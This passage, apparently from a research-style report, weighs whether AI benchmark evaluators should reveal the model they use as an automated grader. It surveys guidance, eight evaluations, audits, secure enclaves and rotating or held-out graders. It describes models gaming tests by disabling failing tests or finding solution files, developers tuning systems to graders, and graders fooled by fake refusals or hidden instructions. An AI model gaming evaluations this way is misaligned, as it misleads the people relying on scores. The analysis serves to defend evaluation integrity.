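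Under the guidance, every system should also face the same graders, rubrics and scoring criteria, which rules out giving each one a different grader to make tuning harder. An evaluator could still draw one grader at random for a whole round, but would have to regrade answers from earlier rounds to keep the rounds comparable.

The guidance covers several problems related to gaming. Under it, evaluators can keep questions or answers private to reduce the risk that a system has trained on them. They should also watch for models that search for answers online, disable failing tests or find solution files in the test environment. These shortcuts happen during the test. The guidance does not discuss a developer who spends months beforehand tuning a model to the grader.

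The guidance does recognise a similar danger in the evaluator's own work. Evaluators often adjust their prompts and settings to get the best performance out of a model, and they can overfit to the test. As a starting point, the guidance suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for these adjustments and reporting results only on the remaining 20% to 30%, with two to five further questions for early experiments. It does not apply the same reasoning to graders, although a score is also less trustworthy when the developer has already used the official grader for tuning.

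In the United States, NIST released its own draft, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and accepted comments until 31 March, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft sets out voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running evaluations and reporting results. The International Network's guidance builds on it and refers evaluators to it for more detail on scoring outputs. No final version of NIST AI 800-2 seems to have appeared by early October.

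NIST invited comments on six topics, including missing practices and when automated benchmarks are more or less useful than other methods. None of the six is about gaming or the secrecy of graders, though commenters could raise either as a missing practice. The list shows only what NIST chose to ask about, so it is weak evidence about the draft itself.

A later draft does seem to address gaming. NIST (2026) opened NIST AI 200-2, the TEVV-Athlon framework for testing and evaluating AI, for comment from 7 August to 6 October. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, reports that a NIST draft, apparently this one, discusses Goodhart's law and warns that a system tuned to a benchmark may perform differently in the real world. This warning is about benchmarks as a whole and would apply whether or not the evaluator named the grader, so it does not settle which details to publish.

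STREAM treats the grader's name as something readers need, while MLCommons treats it as something developers could misuse. None of this guidance explains how to weigh the two risks, so an evaluator that takes both seriously has to work out for itself who would use the name and for what.

### Practices across eight evaluations

Other evaluators have reached their own compromises. OpenAI named GPT-4.1 as the grader for HealthBench and published the grading prompt, medical conversations and rubrics. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions from hundreds of specialists, also names its grader and prints the prompt, but its organisers keep some questions private. Stanford University's HELM project published a general leaderboard in 2025 that used three named graders from different companies on its open-ended tests. Disclosures vary across the many tests in Scale AI's SEAL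 leaderboards.

OpenAI's practice varies by benchmark. It disclosed an ordinary commercial grader for HealthBench and FrontierScience, but kept the specially trained GDPval grader private while letting outsiders submit work to it. This protects the model's weights but gives developers query access, and someone worried about gaming would choose nearly the reverse. An undisclosed grader therefore does not necessarily reflect a policy against gaming, since a company may just not want to release a model it has paid to train.

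Evaluators more often explain why they hide questions than why they hide graders. AILuminate is the only evaluation in the table with a stated reason for keeping its grader secret. The entries for HealthBench, Humanity's Last Exam and HELM describe their 2025 releases.

| Evaluation | Grading model named? | Prompt public? | Rubric or answers public? | Test items public? | Reason given for withholding |
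|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | No | No | Yes, as a general standard | Practice prompts only | Developers could use the grader as a filter or tune to the prompts |
| GDP.xlsx | No | Yes | For three tasks | Three of 70 tasks | Not stated for the grader's name |
| GDPval | Base model only | Not stated | Compares work with an expert's | 220 tasks | Not stated for the grader |
| FrontierScience | Yes, GPT-5 | Yes | In part | In part | To track whether models have trained on the questions |
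| HealthBench | Yes, GPT-4.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not applicable |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Yes, o3-mini | Yes | For the public questions | Most | To detect overfitting |
| HELM Capabilities | Yes, three models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not applicable |
| Scale's SEAL | Varies by test | Varies by test | Varies by test | Varies by test | To keep private questions out of training data |

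## Ways to let a grader be checked without exposing it

Instead of publishing a grader's name or hiding it from everyone, an evaluator can show the grader only to an auditor, name it after the test, or name one grader and hold a second in reserve. Most of these arrangements have had little testing, and existing trials mainly protected the questions rather than the grader.

### Public design and private content

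Truong and colleagues divide a benchmark into content, which they would keep private, and design, which they would publish. Content includes the questions, the answer keys, the decision rule that matches an output to the key, and the procedure that combines the item scores. Design includes what the benchmark measures and the evidence that its scores measure it.

By these definitions, a grader's identity is content, because the grader is the decision rule. Other passages in the paper suggest that the grader's identity should be public. The paper includes "scoring criteria" and "scoring methods" in the public design, and it praises HELM for releasing its scoring scripts. Yet it also objects that Chatbot Arena's public rating formula gives developers something to optimise for, and concludes that rules for combining scores should be private.

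A model grader falls partly on each side of this split. Suppose an evaluator reports that its grader agrees with experts on 85% of answers. This figure is evidence of validity and so part of the design, but it holds only for one model with one prompt. Readers who don't know the model's name have to take the figure on trust, and they won't notice if the evaluator switches models. The best way to apply the split is probably for the evaluator to publish the general marking standard, the validation study and the grader's error rates, and withhold the model's name, the prompt and the rubrics for individual questions.

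Developers then cannot select answers with the official grader or train on its scores, unless they guess which model it is. Overlap can still happen by accident, for example when a developer trains on text that the grader wrote. Outsiders can criticise the test plan but not how well the grader carries it out.

The evidence for the split is case studies. The College Board keeps its SAT questions secret and publishes studies of how well the scores predict college grades. NIST tests face recognition software on images that the vendors never see and reports the error rates. These are good precedents for hiding questions but weak ones for hiding a grader, because judgment isn't needed to score whether a program matched the right person.

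Truong and colleagues also point out that AI tests leak more easily than human exams, because a developer can log every question that reaches its model over the internet. A grader is safer from this kind of leak because the evaluator never has to send it to the developer's model.

### Evaluators with something to sell

An evaluator's interests matter more when it hides more. Truong and colleagues warn that a company that runs a private benchmark while selling access or advice may shape the benchmark to suit paying clients. Their main example is Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers and also ranks models on its SEAL leaderboards. The training data may resemble the test tasks, and the people who write the data may also assess the models, so clients' models could gain an advantage without anyone intending it. Truong and colleagues do not measure either effect, and they credit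 Scale AI with explaining its methods, planning outside review and excluding models that may already have been exposed to the prompts.

Another risk of keeping the grader secret is that a company could use the same model to grade its leaderboard and to filter the training data it sells. Its customers' systems would then learn to produce outputs that the grader scores highly. The customers may never know, and competitors who don't know which model is the grader would have no reason to suspect it.

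An evaluator can reduce this risk without naming the grader. It can disclose which of the developers it ranks are also its customers, and whether it used the grading model in producing the data it sells. Neither disclosure helps a developer tune its model to the grader. Readers still have to trust the disclosures, which is one reason to bring in an auditor.

### Showing the grader to an auditor

An auditor can sign a confidentiality agreement, examine the grader, its prompt and its logs, and publish a conclusion. STREAM already allows something similar for sensitive details in safety reports. Developers learn no more than they would if the evaluator hid the grader completely, so this prevents the same kinds of tuning. The public gets a second opinion but still cannot rerun the grading.

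The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is trying to make outside audits of AI companies normal. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage argues that companies should not be the only ones to certify that their safeguards work. He describes AVERI as closer to a think tank than an auditing firm, though it plans some pilot audits. According to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, AVERI proposes that auditors state how confident they are on a scale of "AI assurance levels". It also proposes that they examine the company as well as the model, because a company can change the risks by changing a system prompt after the audit.

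The same problem arises with graders, since an audit in March does not cover a model that the evaluator substitutes in June. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a technical way to link the audit to the model in use. Its example is a public agency that grades grant applications with a language model and wants to keep the model and rubric secret from applicants.

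The agency would run the grader in a secure enclave, a part of a computer that encrypts its own memory so that even the machine's operator cannot read it. The procedure relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if anything in a file changes:

1. The agency publishes a signed list of hashes for the approved model, rubric, prompt and software.
2. It hashes each application, strips out hidden text that might contain instructions to the grader, and hashes the cleaned version.
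3. When the enclave starts, the processor hashes the grader that is actually loaded and signs the result. An independent verifier compares this with the approved list.
4. The grader scores the application, and the enclave signs a record that links the application, the grader, the time and the score.

If an applicant appeals, an auditor can check that the approved grader produced this score from this application, and that nobody altered it afterwards. Bicakci acknowledges that a biased model or a bad rubric would still pass every check as long as the agency used it consistently. He also sees a conflict of interest if the agency keeps the list of approved hashes itself, and would prefer a regulator, a standards body or a consortium to hold it.

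The proposal has no prototype, and the public list could reveal which model is the grader. If the agency uses a model with public weights and publishes a plain hash of them, an applicant can hash each likely model and look for a match. The agency could prevent this by adding a secret random value before hashing and giving that value only to the auditor. An agency that rents a commercial model does not have the weights, so it would need the provider to run the enclave.

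Attacks tuned to one grader sometimes work on others, so Bicakci is too optimistic in claiming that applicants who cannot observe the grader can systematically exploit it only by studying which applications win funding.

### The double-blind pilot of August 2026

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 27 August 2026) reports that Google DeepMind let outside organisations test one of its models in a secure enclave on Google Cloud. Normally, either the evaluator sends its questions to the developer, who might train on them, or the developer gives the evaluator the model's weights and risks losing valuable property. The pilot aimed to avoid both risks.

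AVERI tested the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with prompts that no model had ever processed, taken from the reserve set of MLCommons's AILuminate benchmark. The Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined, a non-profit, supplied PySyft, the software that coordinated the exchange.

In the procedure described in *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), one party starts the enclave, and the chip signs a hash of the software running on it. Each side checks the signed hash before uploading anything. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model, while the evaluator uploads the prompts and any code for analysing the answers. Each side reviews the other's code, and both must approve before anything runs.

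Either side can black out parts of its code. The software then checks that those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The enclave releases the result to the parties both sides have agreed on.

AVERI and the Singapore institute could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the model's responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

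The technical report does not mention an automated grader inside the enclave. AVERI decrypted the responses to the AILuminate prompts, and its staff evaluated them. The usual procedure, described in MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, is to grade with a set of specialised models. Trask and colleagues do not explain how the Singapore institute graded its responses, and they report no scores from either test. The pilot is therefore evidence that two organisations can keep questions and weights from each other, but not that they can do the same with a grader.

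The design would allow a grader to run inside the enclave, because evaluators can upload their own code and hide parts of it. The easiest case would be a small grader whose weights the evaluator controls. Larger graders would need more hardware. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.3 70B takes up about 140 gigabytes, and the pilot's graphics processor had 80. A commercial grader such as GPT-5 would require its provider to join as a third party with its own secret weights, since sending the answers to the provider would defeat the purpose of the enclave.

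Even then, the enclave would limit only what a developer learns during the test. A developer who had guessed which grader would be used could have spent months tuning a model to it beforehand.

The pilot also depended on Google more than the term "double-blind" suggests. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip maker do not collude against them. In the pilot, Google was both the cloud company and the owner of the model under test. Google's services also signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. Some of the code that ran the model was proprietary, and replacing it would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted that it could not inspect everything. Trask and colleagues disclose all of this and plan to improve it. But half of them work at Google, and OpenMined lists Google among its early funders, so an independent check would be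 valuable.

Still, the pilot was a real advance on a 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, which used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology data set. Trask and colleagues put the extra computation at less than 5%, and identify legal agreements and code review as the main obstacle.

### Blinded platforms

*Insider Knowledge*, the study that leaked parts of a grader to the Crucible system, ends by recommending platforms, such as TIRA, that keep test material away from developers. On TIRA, a developer can submit software instead of finished answers, and the organisers run it on data the developer cannot see.

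A platform like this protects the questions, the reference answers and the rubric. If the organisers also limit how often each developer can submit, developers cannot use repeated official scores to pick their best-scoring version. The platform works less well for systems that call a commercial model over the internet, because the questions then leave the platform. It also cannot stop developers from practising on a grader whose name is public. Outsiders lose little, because the organisers can rerun everything and let researchers submit new software for comparison.

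The TREC Auto-Judge track uses TIRA differently, to test the graders themselves. TREC's *Call for Participation* lists it as one of seven tracks for 2026. Participants submit automated graders, which score the outputs other teams entered in tracks such as RAG and RAGTIME. The organisers then use Kendall's tau to compare each grader's ranking with the host track's official one. In a pilot that ran until the end of January 2026, TREC supplied outputs from four of its 2025 tracks and removed the team names, which makes it harder to favour a particular team.

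The track collects the outputs immediately after the entry deadline, before the graders arrive, so developers cannot adjust the outputs to suit those graders. They may still have tuned to a similar grader beforehand.

A high tau does not guarantee that a grader will remain reliable. *Insider Knowledge* warns that agreement may break down once developers build automated graders into their systems. It therefore suggests simulating these future systems by running existing outputs through filters like Crucible's. The team has distributed its own tests through the Auto-Judge track.

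Researchers could use the same method to test most of the arrangements described here. They could give a system some secret about the grader, measure how inflated its scores are compared with human scores, then add a safeguard and measure again. *Insider Knowledge* proposes this for varied prompts, hidden answer lists and held-out graders, but reports no results for them.

### Naming the grader after the round

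An evaluator can also keep the grader secret until a test round closes and then publish everything. The Auto-Judge track plans to do this with the graders it collects. Under the plan, TREC will publish the software after the track ends and keep it working, so that researchers can try attacks nobody had thought of when the track ran.

If the evaluator names the grader only after the round closes, developers cannot knowingly use it to select entries or train on its scores during the round. Outsiders can then check the grader as thoroughly as if it had been named from the start, and developers can report accidental overlaps they could not have known about earlier. If the evaluator also published a hash of the grader's details and a secret random value before the round, anyone could later confirm that it had not switched graders after seeing the entries.

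Delaying disclosure also delays the audit. If the grader has a serious fault, a wrong ranking may stand for months and influence purchases or investment before anyone finds the fault. A leaderboard that accepts new systems every week has no natural moment for disclosure, so the evaluator would have to divide the year into rounds. The evaluator would also need a new grader after each disclosure, because developers can practise on the old one before the next round.

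### Changing the grader or drawing one at random

Replacing the grader regularly limits how long developers can benefit from tuning to it. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning in German law, replaced its main grader, GPT-5-mini, with GPT-5.4-mini and regraded every answer. It also tested whether each of six graders from five companies differed from human markers by more than the markers differed from one another. The conclusions about broad tiers of systems did not change.

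That is reassuring about broad comparisons, but neighbouring systems within a tier may have swapped places. It is also weak evidence about gaming, because the old and new graders come from the same company and there is no sign that anyone had tuned a system to the old one.

Regrading is cheap if the evaluator has kept the answers. Regrading 50 systems with 500 answers each, at 5,000 input tokens per answer, would take 125 million input tokens. That would cost about $19 to $625 at the April 2026 prices listed by Norman and colleagues, plus the cost of output tokens. Validating the new grader against human experts is likely to cost much more. Rotating graders does not reduce auditability as long as the evaluator names each one, but any part of an exploit that also works on the next grader will remain.

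A random draw tries to get the benefit of rotation within a single round. In an invented example, an evaluator names five graders and will draw one after entries close. A developer finds a trick that adds 20 points under one of them. If a share *t* of the effect carries over to each of the other four, the average gain is

(20 + 4 × 20*t*)/5 = 4 + 16*t*.

| Share that carries over | Gain under the targeted grader | Gain under each of the others | Average gain |
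|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 | 4 |
| Half | 20 | 10 | 12 |
| All | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Without transfer, the draw removes four fifths of the expected gain. With half the effect carrying over, it removes only two fifths.

Without transfer, the developer still has a one-in-five chance of gaining the full 20 points, which may be attractive if only first place matters. Averaging the scores of all five graders would remove that chance while leaving the expected gain the same, but at about five times the grading cost. A patient developer could also look for a different trick for each grader and try to combine them in one answer. If that worked, the gain would be 20 points whichever grader was selected.

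This arrangement loses almost no auditability, because outsiders can examine all five graders in advance. The draw must be outside the evaluator's control, for instance based on public lottery numbers. Otherwise the evaluator could keep drawing until a favoured client did well. No AI leaderboard seems to have tried a random draw. The closest real example is WMT, which averaged the scores of five named graders in 2025. Three of the five gave better scores to a system that people liked less.

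### Checking a named grader with a held-out one

An evaluator can also publish its main grader in full and keep a second one secret as a check. This can detect tuning to the main grader, including unintended tuning, but does not prevent it. Another invented example shows the calculation.

| | Named grader | Held-out grader | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model under suspicion | 72 | 61 | 11 |
| Average of comparison models | 70 | 66 | 4 |

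The 11-point gap alone means little, because the held-out grader may be stricter with every model. It scores the comparison models 4 points lower on average, so the excess gap is 11 − 4 = 7 points.

To see whether 7 points could be chance, the evaluator can repeat the calculation for every question. For question *i*, let *dᵢ* be the suspected model's gap minus the comparison models' average gap. If *s* is the standard deviation of these values over *n* questions, an approximate 95% interval for the excess gap is

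7 ± 1.96*s*/√*n*.

With 200 questions and a standard deviation of 35 points, the interval runs from 2.1 to 11.9. A bootstrap is an alternative for small or uneven samples. The evaluator draws 200 questions at random with replacement, recalculates the excess gap, repeats this a few thousand times, and uses the middle 95% of the results as the interval. *BenGER* uses a bootstrap for its smaller set of tasks and the formula for its larger ones.

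This interval accounts only for chance variation in which questions were on the test. The gap between the two graders also varies among honest models. Suppose ten comparison models have gaps that average 4 points, with a standard deviation of 3. About 95% of the time, the gap for another untuned model would then fall between −3.1 and 11.1. The suspected model's gap of 11 is just inside that range, so a result that looks clear based on the questions alone becomes borderline when the evaluator also accounts for variation among models. An evaluator who checks 40 honest models should also expect about one to exceed the upper limit by chance.

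A large excess gap may have causes other than tuning. The named grader may be biased towards its own model family, or the held-out grader may mark down a style that human readers find good. The suspected model may also be better at something that only the named grader rewards. The choice of comparison models can also distort the result. If their developers tuned to the named grader as well, their average gap will be too large and the excess will look too small. If they are much weaker than the suspected model, the gap may arise only because the graders use different parts of the scale.

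The medical training experiment by Liu, Harrington and colleagues amounted to such a check. The model with the largest gap had trained with a relative of the official grader, not the grader itself, so an excess gap cannot show which model a developer trained with or whether the developer knew the official grader's name.

Human grades are the best way to follow up a suspicious gap. Experts should regrade a random sample of answers from the suspected model and the comparison models without knowing which model wrote each answer. If they regraded only the answers on which the graders disagree most, the named grader would probably look too generous for any model. If the experts agree with the held-out grader about the suspected model, the extra points from the named grader were probably inflation.

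The evaluator also has to protect the held-out grader. Publishing its score for every entry would give developers a new target to optimize for, so it is safer to publish only whether a model passed the check, and to name the grader when it is no longer in use. Until then, outsiders can examine the main grader freely but have to trust the evaluator, or an auditor, about the held-out one.

The gap does not measure errors that both graders share. If tuning adds 10 undeserved points under the named grader and 3 under the held-out one, the excess gap is 7, and the other 3 points go undetected. If padding adds 10 points under both, the excess gap is zero. A held-out grader from an unrelated model family is less likely to share the named grader's errors, but gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 both gave high scores to fake refusals, which shows how completely two graders can fail together. The evaluator therefore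 needs human experts to regrade some answers even when the two graders agree.
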